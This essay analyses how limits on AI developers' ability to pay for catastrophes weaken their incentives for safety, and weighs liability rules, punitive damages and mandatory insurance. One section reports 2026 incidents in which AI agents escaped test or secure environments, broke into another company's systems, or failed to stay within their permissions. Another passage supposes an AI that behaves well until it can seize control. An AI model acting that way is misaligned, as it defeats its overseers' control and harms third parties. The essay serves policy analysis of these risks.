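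This holds as long as the stake is between $100bn and the loss. If owners with a stake in this range expect a rescue to reduce it by 20%, they therefore spend about $0.22bn less on safety, whether the stake began at $200bn or $900bn.

The percentage fall in safety spending can also mislead because a 41% fall and an 82% fall both leave the chance of disaster at 6.7 times what it should be. The owners cut the last dollars spent on safety, which are still valuable against a rare but enormous loss.

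All of these figures depend on a curve invented for illustration. Nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety spending reduces the chance of an AI catastrophe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) is the closest recent work, and it models safety spending by an AI company and the businesses that use its products. In the model, the cost of accidents falls as a power of the amount of safety training data, just as other errors shrink when AI models get more data. But Tsoy applies this only to smaller failures, such as bad advice or offensive output, and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

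A curve of that kind falls more slowly than the exponential one. If the chance of disaster is 1% divided by (1 + *x*/$1bn), the first $1bn of spending halves it and the second reduces it to a third of its original level. The best spending against a $1tn loss is then $2.16bn, but owners with $150bn at stake spend $0.22bn, or 90% less. Their risk is 0.82% instead of 0.32%. Spending falls by a larger percentage than under the exponential curve, but the risk is 2.6 times what it would be with the best spending, rather than 6.7 times.

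The price of safety matters as much as the shape of the curve. If each reduction in risk on the exponential curve cost twice as much, the best spending would rise to $3.22bn, but the owners with $150bn would spend nothing. An analyst should try several curves and report the changes in both risk and spending.

### Several possible disasters

A real developer might cause losses of many sizes. If the same precaution reduces all of them by the same proportion, the analyst can replace *p*(*x*)L with the sum of the expected losses. To calculate the losses that the owners take into account, the analyst uses the same sum but limits each loss to S.

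The earlier example had four possible disasters, costing from $10bn to $10tn, with total expected harm of $3.4bn a year. Owners with $150bn at stake count only $0.58bn of that harm. If the exponential curve applies to all four risks, the best level of spending is $1.22bn a year, but these owners spend nothing. Owners with $1.5tn at stake count $1.7bn, half the expected harm, and spend $0.53bn.

A single safety budget rarely works like this, though. Fixing a flaw that leaks customers' data may do nothing to stop someone from making a virus. A developer with $150bn at stake has a strong incentive to prevent the $10bn accident, and may do that well while neglecting measures that help only against the $10tn one. Its total safety budget would then be a poor guide to how much it was doing to prevent catastrophes.

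### Launching a model that shouldn't be launched

The owners also have to decide whether to run the risk at all. In the $1tn example, even a developer that takes the best precautions costs society $3.30bn a year, made up of $2.30bn in spending and $1bn in remaining expected harm. A model that brings in less than that isn't worth having. (This treats the developer's profit as the whole benefit of the model, although customers would usually benefit too.)

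Owners with $150bn at stake face a cost of only $1.41bn, so they would launch a model they expected to make a profit of $1.5bn a year before these costs. They would spend so little on safety that the model would cost society about $7.1bn.

By the same arithmetic, such owners wouldn't choose to insure, even if someone offered full cover at a fair price. Suppose an insurer could see exactly how careful the developer was and charged a premium equal to the expected harm. An insured developer would do best to spend $2.30bn on safety and $1bn on the premium. That would be ideal for everyone else, but it would cost the owners $3.30bn instead of $1.41bn, and most of the premium would cover losses they would otherwise leave to the victims. Shavell proves more generally that owners who care only about their average return never voluntarily insure against a loss larger than their assets. Owners who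 dislike risk may insure, but only if their assets are above a certain level.

Trout lists several other reasons why developers may spend the wrong amount on safety, even if they could pay for all the damage they caused. Companies racing for market share may neglect safety, competitors can copy safety research without paying for it, and founders of young companies tend to be overconfident. The model isolates the effect of a limited ability to pay, so it leaves out these reasons and the ordinary commercial reasons to be careful, such as keeping customers.

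### When liability depends on carelessness

Everything so far assumes strict liability. Now suppose the rule is negligence, and a court would require exactly the best level of precaution, $2.30bn a year. A developer that spends this much owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway, but one that spends less risks its whole stake.

Owners with $400bn at stake would spend $1.39bn under strict liability. If they spent the same under negligence, they would still face a 0.25% chance of losing $400bn, which costs them $1bn a year on average and brings the total to $2.39bn. Meeting the negligence standard costs $2.30bn and removes the liability, so they meet it. Owners with $300bn at stake would face a total cost of only $2.10bn if they ignored the standard, so they ignore it.

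| Owners' stake | Spending under strict liability | Chance of disaster | Spending under negligence | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | None | 1% | None | 1% |
| $150bn | $0.41bn | 0.67% | $0.41bn | 0.67% |
| $300bn | $1.10bn | 0.33% | $1.10bn | 0.33% |
| $400bn | $1.39bn | 0.25% | $2.30bn | 0.10% |
| $1.5tn | $2.30bn | 0.10% | $2.30bn | 0.10% |

The switch comes at a stake of about $368bn. Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009), in *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, give a convenient way to find it:

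$$\text{cut-off} = \max_x \frac{x_{\text{best}} - x}{p(x)}$$

Owners will ignore the standard if their wealth is below a certain cut-off. To find it, the analyst takes each level of spending below the standard, divides the money saved by the chance of disaster at that level, and picks the largest result. In this example, the largest result is about $370bn, at spending of $1.30bn, where the owners save $1bn and the risk is 0.27%. With a $10tn loss, the cut-off rises to $3.68tn, so owners with $1.5tn would ignore the standard and spend $2.71bn, as they would under strict liability.

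A negligence rule thus narrows the incentive gap for developers in the middle of the wealth range but not for the poorest. If a developer meets the standard and the disaster happens anyway, victims collect nothing from the developer, even if it has hundreds of billions of dollars in cash. A complying developer also bears only $2.30bn of the $3.30bn that its activity costs each year, so it may still launch a model that isn't worth the risk.

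### If courts get the standard wrong

The advantage of a negligence rule depends on courts requiring the right amount of care. They would have to judge how much each precaution costs and how well it works, which nobody knows for frontier AI. They would also be judging after a catastrophe, and Stremitzer and Tabbach point to hindsight bias, the tendency to find conduct careless because it turned out badly.

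| Yearly spending the court requires | Stake at which owners comply | Chance of disaster if they do |
|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $100bn | 0.37% |
| $2.30bn (the best level) | $368bn | 0.10% |
| $3bn | $739bn | 0.05% |
| $3.5bn | Nobody complies | Not applicable |

A negligence rule that requires too much safety spending can lead developers to spend less. If the rule requires $3bn, a developer with $400bn at stake stops complying and cuts its spending to $1.39bn. Above $3.30bn, even a developer that could pay for the whole disaster would rather accept liability than comply, and negligence then works exactly like strict liability.

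A lax standard raises safety spending by some developers and lowers it by others. If courts require only $1bn, owners with $150bn at stake raise their spending from $0.41bn to $1bn. Owners with $1.5tn at stake cut theirs from $2.30bn to $1bn, because extra care no longer reduces what they owe. Courts could even do better by setting a lower standard for a developer known to be short of money. Owners with $200bn at stake would ignore a $2.30bn standard, spend $0.69bn and leave the risk at 0.50%, but they would comply with a $1.69bn standard, which would reduce the risk to 0.18%.

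The calculation assumes that a careless developer pays for any disaster that happens, including one that proper care wouldn't have prevented. In principle, the law holds it responsible only for harm that its carelessness caused. Suppose a court could always tell the difference. If owners with $400bn at stake spend $1.39bn on safety, they face a 0.25% chance of disaster, but 0.10 percentage points of that would have remained even with proper care. They would risk paying only for the other 0.15 points, which lowers the expected cost of ignoring the standard from $2.39bn to $1.99bn. Complying costs $2.30bn, so ignoring the standard would become the cheaper option.

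A court will rarely know whether better testing would have prevented a particular catastrophe, so it might ask whether carelessness was more likely than not to be the cause. A developer could then spend $1.61bn a year, which leaves its risk at twice the level the standard would achieve, and argue that the disaster was as likely as not to have happened anyway. It would owe nothing, and would save $0.69bn a year compared with meeting the standard.

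Stremitzer and Tabbach prefer proportional liability, under which a careless developer always pays, but only for the fraction of the harm that its carelessness probably caused. For the owners with $400bn at stake, that fraction is 60%, or $600bn of the $1tn. They would still lose everything, so they still comply, and the cut-off stays at $368bn. The rule also works better than ordinary negligence when the standard of care is set too high. Stremitzer and Tabbach cite evidence that many courts already award full damages when the cause is uncertain. That would preserve the result in the first table, but those cases mostly concern medical malpractice and similar injuries.

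### Measures that make a disaster smaller

Precaution in Shavell's model makes a disaster less likely without changing its size. Other measures, such as a system for shutting down every copy of a model within minutes, could limit the damage from an attack but wouldn't stop it from starting. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, compare the two kinds and find that a shortage of assets affects them quite differently.

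Suppose the chance of disaster is fixed at 1% a year, and a shutdown system costing $1bn a year would reduce the loss from $1tn to $200bn. The system would prevent $8bn of expected harm a year, so it is well worth the money for society. But owners with $150bn at stake would gain nothing from it, because either loss would ruin them and the system doesn't make disaster less likely.

Owners with $250bn at stake could survive the smaller disaster, but they won't buy the system either. Without it, they expect to lose 1% of $250bn, or $2.5bn a year. With it, they pay $1bn and expect to lose another $2bn. In general, owners buy a measure that costs *z* a year and reduces the loss to $L_1$ only if

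$$S \ge L_1 + \frac{z}{p}$$

In this case, the stake must be at least $300bn. The measure has to bring the loss far enough below the stake to cover the measure's cost.

Owners who can choose how much to spend on limiting the harm from an accident will spend either nothing or the right amount. Spending a little is a waste of money if they would be ruined anyway, and owners who mean to stay solvent bear all the harm, so they spend the right amount. A developer can therefore look careful about preventing accidents yet have no serious plan for limiting the harm they do. A negligence rule also helps if courts treat the absence of a shutdown system as careless. Owners would then install one once their stake reached $100bn instead of $300bn, because doing so would free them from liability.

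Many real precautions reduce both the chance of harm and its size. Releasing a model slowly, to a few customers at first, makes misuse less likely and limits how many people it can affect. For measures like this, Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest find a mixture of the two patterns. Owners with small stakes spend too little, their spending rises with the stake, and at some point it jumps to the right level.

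### When a developer can spend too much

A shortage of assets can also lead owners to spend too much on one kind of precaution. In a second paper, *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (2004), Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest identify two ways this can happen.

Owners may substitute one precaution for another. Suppose a developer can both buy the shutdown system and spend more to reduce the chance of disaster along the exponential curve. The best plan is to buy the system and spend another $0.69bn on prevention, which leaves a 0.5% chance of a $200bn loss. Owners with $250bn at stake do better by skipping the system and spending $0.92bn on prevention. That is a third more prevention spending than in the best plan, and it lowers the chance of disaster to 0.4% a year. But each disaster now costs $1tn, so expected harm is $4bn a year instead of $1bn. The developer would look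 unusually safe to someone who considered only how often it had accidents. The owners would buy the system only if their stake were above about $544bn.

The other way depends on where the money for precaution comes from. Shavell assumed that precaution doesn't reduce what is left to pay victims. In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, Beard (1990) considered an injurer that pays for precaution and compensation from the same funds, and showed that it may take too much care as well as too little. Money spent on safety can't later go to victims, so if the disaster happens, the victims have in effect paid for the precaution.

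Suppose a start-up has $100m and a 50% chance of causing $100m of harm. Spending $20m on a precaution would reduce that chance to 35%. This would prevent $15m of expected harm, so the precaution isn't worth its cost. The owners would buy it anyway, because it reduces their own expected loss from $50m to $48m, which is the $20m they spend plus a 35% chance of losing the remaining $80m.

Beard also found that care doesn't always increase with wealth. Once the start-up's assets exceeded the most it could owe, it would have to pay for the precaution entirely with its own money and would stop buying it.

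*On the Judgment Proof Problem* argues that when care costs money, firms take more of it under strict liability than under negligence, the reverse of Shavell's ranking. For rare catastrophes, the effect of paying for care and damages from the same funds is far too small to matter. The discount on precaution is only as large as the chance of disaster, which was 35% for the start-up but is at most 1% for the frontier developer. Owners with $150bn at stake would spend about $4m a year more than the simple model predicts, and would still be $1.9bn short of the best level. With $400bn at stake, they would still spend more under negligence (about $2.30bn) than under strict liability (about $1.39bn).

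## Checking the prediction against how firms behave

The spending curves in the worked examples are invented, but economists have tested the prediction behind them, mainly on polluters. The prediction is that firms unable to pay for the harm they might do take less care than firms that can. The results support this fairly well for small companies, but provide much less evidence about companies worth a trillion dollars. Trout now thinks other distortions matter more for AI developers.

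### The Texas bond rule

The most convincing test comes from the oil and gas fields of Texas. Drilling can contaminate groundwater, wells can blow out, and a company that stops producing has to plug its wells. Many producers were so small that they could go bankrupt and leave unplugged "orphan" wells to the state. In June 2001 the legislature required every producer to post a bond. A firm could deposit money or buy a surety bond, under which an insurer promises to pay the state up to a fixed amount if the firm fails and leaves environmental costs behind. Insurers charge more to firms with bad records or weak finances, so the premium makes a firm pay for risks it could previously escape through bankruptcy.

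Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used the fact that Texas introduced the rule in stages. Each firm had to comply when it next renewed its yearly license, between March 2002 and February 2003. The renewal month depended on when the firm had first filed, so firms that had to comply early were otherwise much like those that had to comply late.

Small firms left the industry in large numbers. The *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”* reports that 14.9% of producers active before 1997 left in the year the rule took effect, up from 9.2% the year before. The share rose from 16.5% to 28.3% among the smallest fifth, which had revenue of roughly $27,000 a year or less, but barely changed among the largest fifth, from 7.0% to 7.1%. Output fell by about 5% on average among the smallest 80% of firms, but Boomhower's dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy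 in Energy Markets* (2015), found no effect on output among the largest 20%.

The environmental record improved too.

| Outcome | All firms | Smallest 80% of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Orphan wells per lease, left by firms that quit the industry | Down 65% | Down 76% |
| Violations of water-protection rules | Down 25% | Down 33% |
| Blowouts per active drilling rig | Down 69% | Not measured |

The figure for blowouts is the least reliable. Only about half of the blowout records had a permit number identifying the driller, so Boomhower used monthly totals for the whole state and could not check whether small firms accounted for the fall. Using Louisiana, which had no such rule change, as a comparison, he estimated a fall of 51%.

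Some of the improvement came from a change in who was drilling. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) reports that many small drillers cut production and those with the worst environmental records left altogether. This change is good for groundwater, but it doesn't show how much more careful the remaining firms became. Some careful firms may also have left, because the cost of underwriting a small bond can push its price well above the harm the insurer expects.

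The largest effect in the table is on well abandonment, which also isn't a matter of precaution in the usual sense. A driller that abandons its well avoids the predictable cost of plugging it. Blowouts are much more like the rare accidents in Shavell's model, but they are the outcome with the weakest data.

The rule also didn't solve the problem permanently. *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (Cowan, 2026) put the state's bill for plugging and cleaning up orphan wells at a record $202m. The bill has risen because there are more orphan wells, they are deeper and the work costs more. This doesn't contradict the sharp fall after 2002, but most of the estimates cover only about three years on either side of the change.

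### Parent companies and pollution

A second test, of large companies, uses the Supreme Court's 1998 ruling in *Bestfoods*, which made it harder to force a parent company to pay for cleaning up a subsidiary's pollution. Some federal appeals courts had held parents responsible more readily than others, so the ruling gave parents new protection in those courts' regions and changed little elsewhere.

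Pat Akey and Ian Appel compared the two groups in *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021). Toxic emissions from subsidiaries whose parents gained protection rose by 5% to 9% relative to the others. The cause seems to be lower investment in pollution controls rather than higher production. The study is therefore better evidence about how much care firms take than the Texas one, where firms' departures account for part of the result. The effect varied with how close a subsidiary was to insolvency, as the theory predicts.

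The study has weaknesses. It relies on emissions that plants estimate and report themselves, and it assumes that pollution in the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Emissions are also a routine by-product of running a plant, so a company that lets them rise by 7% hasn't necessarily made an explosion 7% more likely.

The closest parallel in AI is xAI, because victims might be unable to hold its parent, SpaceX, liable. In the study, subsidiaries polluted more when their parents became harder to sue, even though the parents became no poorer.

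### Moving hazardous work to small firms

A company can also avoid liability by leaving the dangerous work to a firm with few assets. Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins looked for this in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990). During the 1970s, American workers became more likely to win compensation for diseases that appear decades after exposure, such as cancers caused by chemicals at work. Ringleb and Wiggins compared industries where the risk of such diseases was higher and lower, and found that small firms had become more numerous in the hazardous ones. They estimated that the wish to avoid liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by about 20% between 1967 and 1980.

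That estimate is hard to trust, because hazardous industries differ from safe ones in many other ways, and the 1970s also brought new safety regulation and upheaval in manufacturing. A 2002 study by Anna Alberini and David Austin compared toxic releases across American states. Accidents were less common in states with strict liability than in those with a negligence rule, except among the smallest firms, as one would expect if those firms couldn't pay under either rule. Boomhower makes the same criticism of this comparison, because states with strict liability may differ from the others in other ways.

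A newer study, *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026), tracked hundreds of thousands of oil and gas wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas between 1992 and 2023. About 8% changed operators in a typical year, and low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. Five years after a sale, wells that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged than similar unsold wells, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026). Compared with wells that a large firm had kept, the gap was about 9 points for wells that went from a large firm to a small one and about 13 for wells that went from one small firm to another.

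Some of these sales may have a more innocent explanation. A small firm with low running costs can make money from a well that a large firm would close, and wells sold to small firms were indeed more likely to stay in production. But low running costs don't explain why wells that had already stopped producing stayed unplugged. Plugging a well typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, so the sellers may have picked out the wells that were most expensive to plug. The study can't rule that out because it had no random assignment like the Texas renewal dates.

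A large AI developer could similarly leave its riskiest products to a start-up. This is more plausible for applications built on a model than for the model itself, because training a frontier model costs far more than most start-ups can pay.

### From oil wells to frontier models

A "large" driller in the Texas study had revenue above roughly $1m a year. Anthropic's revenue, at its third-quarter rate, is about 65,000 times that threshold. The large drillers hardly reacted to the bond rule because they could already pay for the damage. Boomhower roughly estimates the harm from one orphan well at $120,000, which is more than a year's revenue for at least two in five producers but easily affordable for a company earning millions. The large drillers' behavior therefore doesn't show that only small firms can be judgment-proof.

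It therefore makes more sense to compare the harm with what the owners have at stake. If the Texas pattern holds, Anthropic's owners, with about $1.63tn to lose in December, should behave like large drillers towards a $20bn accident, which would cost about 1% of that amount. They would behave like small drillers towards a $10tn catastrophe, which would cost about six times that amount. But this extrapolates from firms worth a few hundred thousand dollars, and only the theory justifies doing so.

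The other difference is that Texas drillers and their insurers had experience to draw on. Drillers were abandoning about 16 wells a month before the rule and about three a month afterwards. They knew roughly what plugging a well cost, and insurers could check a customer's violations before setting a price. Nobody has a comparable record for AI catastrophes. A developer may misjudge the chance of a disaster so badly that a limit on what it would have to pay barely affects its decisions.

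Research on defective products has also produced contrary results. Trout reviewed that research and found that stronger liability sometimes does little or nothing for safety, and that it can either increase or reduce innovation. Customers who can tell that a product is dangerous will stop buying it, which gives the maker a reason to be careful whether or not anyone can sue. This probably applies to an AI model that gives its users bad advice, but it applies much less to a pandemic, where most victims would have had no dealings with the developer, just as most people who drink polluted groundwater have never bought oil from the driller.

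### Trout's objection

Trout accepts that there is strong evidence of judgment-proof behavior among polluters. In his earlier work on AI insurance he, like Weil, had treated such behavior as the main distortion in the industry. When he examined developers' finances and incentives in 2025, he was surprised to conclude that it wasn't.

One reason was his solvency test, in which most of the key companies had far more than $20bn. His more general reason was that the standard model is too simple. In it, a company cares only about the money it has now, and not about the profits it expects to make later, the privileges it would lose in bankruptcy, or anything its leaders want besides money. His gut feeling is that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't act much differently if OpenAI and xAI had to keep $20bn, or even $80bn, in cash at all times in case of a major accident. If he's right, something other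 than a shortage of assets must be driving their decisions.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, lists insolvency fourth among five reasons why developers take too little care. He finds several better explanations, above all competition for market share. For a start-up that is losing money quickly, he argues, the most obvious threat to its survival is falling behind its competitors, not a rare disaster. Trout works for an AI insurance company but says he finished the research before joining it.

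The point about future profits is right, but the owners' stake (S) already includes them. Anthropic's owners would count only a quarter of a $1tn loss if they had only the company's cash at stake, whereas they would count all of it with their stake valued at the December share price.

Motives other than money are harder to include. Suppose a developer's leaders would hate to cause a disaster so much that they treat it as costing them a further amount, B, on top of whatever their company would lose. They would then choose the level of safety spending, *x*, that minimises

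$$x + p(x)\,[\min(L,\ S) + B]$$

In the earlier example of a $1tn disaster, owners with $150bn at stake spent $0.41bn a year on safety, when the best amount was $2.30bn. If B were $200bn, they would spend $1.25bn. They would spend the best amount only if B were $850bn, the part of the loss they could not pay for. A B that large isn't absurd, because some people would give up any sum to avoid killing a million others. The limit on what their company can pay would make little difference to how much such leaders spend on safety.

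But Altman and Musk might instead ignore a $20bn reserve because they don't believe a disaster will happen. Suppose the owners think the chance of disaster without any precautions is 0.1% a year when it is really 1%. Even if they expected to pay the full $1tn, they would spend nothing on safety, because each dollar spent would seem to save them at most a dollar. On these numbers, overconfidence does more damage than a shortage of assets. Trout's thought experiment can't distinguish leaders who already care enough to need no extra incentive from those who badly need one because they don't see the danger.

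The simple model doesn't predict much of a reaction from Altman either. OpenAI was worth $300bn at the time. With the same curve and the same $1tn loss, a $20bn reserve supplied by new investors would raise the owners' stake to $320bn and their best safety budget from $1.10bn to $1.16bn a year. An $80bn reserve would raise the budget to $1.34bn. For xAI, then worth $80bn, the model predicts that the best budget would stay at zero with a $20bn reserve but rise to $0.47bn with an $80bn one. Only this last prediction clearly conflicts with Trout's gut feeling.

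### Losses far above $20bn

Trout chose $20bn because he was asking about insurance, so we can learn little from his test about the catastrophes that worry Weil. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated 800 times as much, and a company that could easily survive a $20bn bill may have far too little money to pay for that.

Trout's finding therefore supports his narrower point that insurers can do little about the largest developers' insolvency, but it doesn't show that insolvency is unimportant. He wrote in 2026 that a large enough catastrophe would leave AI companies unable to pay, and that victims or taxpayers would in effect be subsidizing the risk.

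Pointing to larger losses doesn't fully answer him, however. A $10tn disaster would leave developers insolvent, but whether their leaders would be more careful if they could pay for the damage depends on the same motives and beliefs as before.

Some of Trout's evidence fits either explanation. He cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to have a higher priority. When the question gave work on biased AI decisions as one example of such research, fewer respondents chose "much more", which suggests they thought companies were neglecting catastrophic risks in particular. He attributes the neglect to competition, because preventing a rare disaster wins few customers. But a judgment-proof company would neglect the same risks, because it couldn't pay for the damage.

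### What developers did in 2026

Events in 2026 gave some evidence of how developers behave when their systems cause trouble. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched its own systems and found that its agents had also escaped from a test environment. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

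In late September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models because one of its agents had escaped a secure environment and reached the internet, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. It decided not to resume training the model responsible. It also held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI's head of safety systems said did not reliably stay within its permissions.

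No court had ordered either company to pay large damages over these incidents. A developer will evidently give up some revenue and time for safety without such an order, which gives some support to Trout's view. Liability may still have played a part, because a company can act when it expects to be sued.

The pauses also don't test the judgment-proof prediction, which is about losses too large for a company to pay. As far as anyone knows, the break-ins did damage that OpenAI and Anthropic could easily pay for. A company that expected to pay for every such accident would have good reason to prevent them, even if it didn't care about a $10tn catastrophe. Stopping an agent from escaping might prevent both the small accidents and the catastrophe, so the pauses don't show which the companies had in mind.

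The companies had plenty of other reasons to pause. Customers might leave, politicians were paying attention, and the companies' leaders may have been frightened. Altman called even a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, thought the companies' calls for caution were partly meant to win over investors before they sold shares. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay calling for slower development, and another model six days after that. Its draft prospectus described frequent, overlapping releases as "inherent to remaining at the frontier". Boomhower could compare firms that had to post a bond with similar firms that didn't have to yet, but there is no otherwise identical company with ten times as much to lose to compare with OpenAI.

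Anthropic reported that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July, according to Hindustan Times. This is weak evidence the other way, although the share sounds low for a company that warns of existential risks. The figure covers one week, from before the August pause was announced, and leaves out salaries and the computing that safeguards use once a model is on sale. It also depends on what Anthropic counts as safety, since work that makes a model more reliable can make it both safer and easier to sell.

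Even a perfect figure for safety spending would have to be compared with the best amount to spend, which depends on how much it costs to reduce the risk. Suppose Anthropic's research computing costs $20bn a year, so that 6% of it is $1.2bn. On the curve used in the earlier example, the best amount to spend against a $1tn disaster is $2.30bn, so $1.2bn is about half of what it should be. If each reduction in risk cost a quarter as much, the best amount would be $0.92bn, and $1.2bn would be too much. A low figure could result as easily from competition or overconfidence as from a limit on what Anthropic could pay. The draft prospectus called safety work "resource-intensive" but didn't say how much the company spends on it.

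## Judging how much each proposed remedy would close the gap

A remedy can increase what victims collect after a catastrophe, or what the developer pays before one, while the developer can still decide to be more careful. Some proposals greatly increase one amount without changing the other, so an analyst should score each proposal on both.

The comparison uses one developer and three sizes of disaster. Victims could collect $150bn from the developer, and its owners have the same amount at stake. The developer could pay for a $100bn disaster in full, but a $1tn disaster would leave $850bn unpaid and a $10tn disaster would leave $9.85tn unpaid. On the exponential curve used earlier, the owners spend $0.41bn a year on preventing the $1tn disaster, but the best amount is $2.30bn.

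An upfront charge makes a developer more careful only if taking more care lowers the charge. A fixed charge of $1bn a year may persuade the developer's owners not to launch a model at all, but if they launch it anyway, they will pay the same however safe it is.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would use small accidents to charge developers for large risks. Suppose a developer releases a flawed AI agent that breaks into other companies' systems and does $100m of damage. Experts persuade the court that the same release carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1tn loss, which is an expected harm of $1bn. The court awards the victims $100m in compensation and adds $1bn in punitive damages, and the developer can easily pay the $1.1bn.

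The $1bn needs two corrections. If the $1tn disaster had happened, the developer would have lost its $150bn anyway, so only the other $850bn is missing from its calculations, and the extra award should be $850m. The second correction is larger. The award is right only if every such release causes a revealing accident. If one release in ten does, owners planning a release expect to pay a tenth of the award, so the award has to be ten times as large. With *q* for the chance of the disaster and *r* for the chance of the smaller accident,

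$$\text{punitive award} = \frac{q}{r}\,(L - S)$$

An award above $150bn would bankrupt the developer, so part of it would again go unpaid. The smaller accident must therefore be at least six times as likely as the disaster for the $1tn loss, and about 66 times as likely for the $10tn loss. The method needs more small accidents when the developer can pay less. For a start-up with $200m, it would need about 5,000 for every $1tn disaster.

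If courts set the award correctly, and safety spending reduced both risks by the same proportion, the owners would take the whole $1tn into account and spend the full $2.30bn on safety. But the victims of an actual $1tn disaster would collect slightly less than without the remedy, because the developer would already have paid some of its money to the victims of the smaller accidents.

Trout doubts that the method would work in practice, partly because harms that reliably accompany an uninsurable risk may be hard to find. He also expects courts' estimates of the connection to be improvised, vary widely and miss much of what experts know. The estimates of the two groups in the adversarial collaboration on AI risk differed by a factor of about 170. If juries differed as much, the same accident could add $1bn to the damages in one court and $6m in another. Developers would get only weak, unreliable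 information about what to fix, and Trout suspects they might consider good lawyers a more dependable investment than safety.

Erratic awards are less damaging than they look, because owners who care about their average return respond to the average award. Even if awards averaged only a tenth of the right amount, the owners would take $235bn of the loss into account instead of $150bn and spend $0.85bn on safety, about twice as much as before. Awards that depended mainly on the quality of the lawyers would be worse, because owners could reduce them by hiring better lawyers without making anything safer.

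A developer might also prevent the small accidents that lead to lawsuits without reducing the large risk. For example, it could stop its agents from reaching other companies' systems without finding out why they had tried to. Weil would allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. The court would have to estimate that extent too, which would be difficult.

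American law doesn't allow any of this. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil concedes that no court has based them on harm that might have happened to other people but didn't. Judges would have to change the rules for every kind of injury, not only those involving AI, so he thinks legislation is the likelier route. Trout adds that such awards might violate the constitutional right to due process. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards much above nine times the compensation would be constitutional. Punitive damages of $1bn would be ten times compensation of $100m, which might be allowed, but a hundred times compensation of $10m. But the court has sometimes taken potential harm into account. In 1993 it upheld punitive damages of $10m in a case with $19,000 of actual damage, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the victim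 millions.

Some risks may give no warning. An AI system that behaved well until it could seize control would cause no accidents that revealed the danger, so *r* would be zero and no award could be large enough. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, accepts that his method would not work for such risks and that developers would have too little reason to reduce them.

### Requiring developers to insure

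Lawmakers could instead require developers to carry liability insurance. Weil wants the required coverage to grow with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities, according to the notice of a talk he gave at Harvard College (2026). Trout compares two ways to design such a requirement.

In the version he considers worse, many companies that build or use AI would each have to carry about $100m of cover for all sorts of harm. Insurers would compete to sell these policies, exclude catastrophic risks wherever the law let them, and use claims as they came in to work out what to charge. The largest companies would meet the requirement through captives, which are insurers they own.

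Trout prefers to require insurance only from the few developers at the frontier, and only for specified catastrophes, with policy limits of $2bn or more. Insurers couldn't exclude biological weapons or attacks on infrastructure. They would need a high rating for financial strength, and captives, which are owned by the companies they insure, wouldn't count. He expects insurers to charge 6% to 10% of the limit each year for a few hundred million dollars of such cover, and to refuse to sell much more than $500m. If no developer could buy the required cover, the requirement would amount to a ban. CSIS similarly argues that for many businesses, an activity they can't insure is in effect prohibited.

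His solution is a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, in this case the developers. Members would pay premiums according to their risk and get back any surplus. If the developers failed to set one up, the government could force insurance companies to cover them through a joint pool, probably at higher prices.

For victims, a $2bn policy adds little. They could collect $152bn instead of $150bn, and a $1tn disaster would still leave $848bn unpaid.

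The effect on the developer depends on how the insurer sets the premium. Suppose the insurer charges ten times its expected payout. At the developer's current 0.67% chance of disaster, the premium is $133m a year, or 6.7% of the limit. If the insurer could see how careful the developer was and adjusted the premium to match, the owners would raise their safety spending from $0.41bn to $0.53bn, and expected harm would fall from $6.7bn a year to $5.9bn. If the insurer couldn't see how careful the developer was, the owners wouldn't change their safety spending.

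Trout favors the mutual mainly because insurers work to prevent accidents they would have to pay for, and less because of the premium. The insurers of American nuclear plants employ engineers who inspect the plants. Members of the industry's mutual must also join its self-policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout describes how the institute once caused a utility's two top executives to leave by telling the utility's board and the federal regulator about warnings the executives had ignored.

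An insurer with $2bn at risk has only a seventy-fifth as much to lose from the disaster as the developer's owners, but it could still be more careful than they are. One reason is that it has no product to launch, so it is less prone to overconfidence. Trout thinks the developer most willing to race ahead is probably the one that most underestimates the danger. Another reason is that an insurer covering every developer benefits from safety research that helps all of them, while a single developer pays for research that its competitors can copy.

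However, correcting overconfidence may take a much larger policy. Suppose the owners believe the risk is a tenth of what it really is, so they spend nothing on safety. A $2bn policy priced at ten times the true expected payout still wouldn't get them to spend anything. A $20bn policy on the same terms would cost them about $0.9bn a year and lead them to spend $0.77bn on safety. But $20bn is Trout's upper limit for what commercial insurers could cover.

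### What cyber insurance suggests

Schwarcz and Wolff, academics who study insurance and cybersecurity, doubt that insurers would do this job well, based on more than two decades of cyber insurance (*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, 2025).

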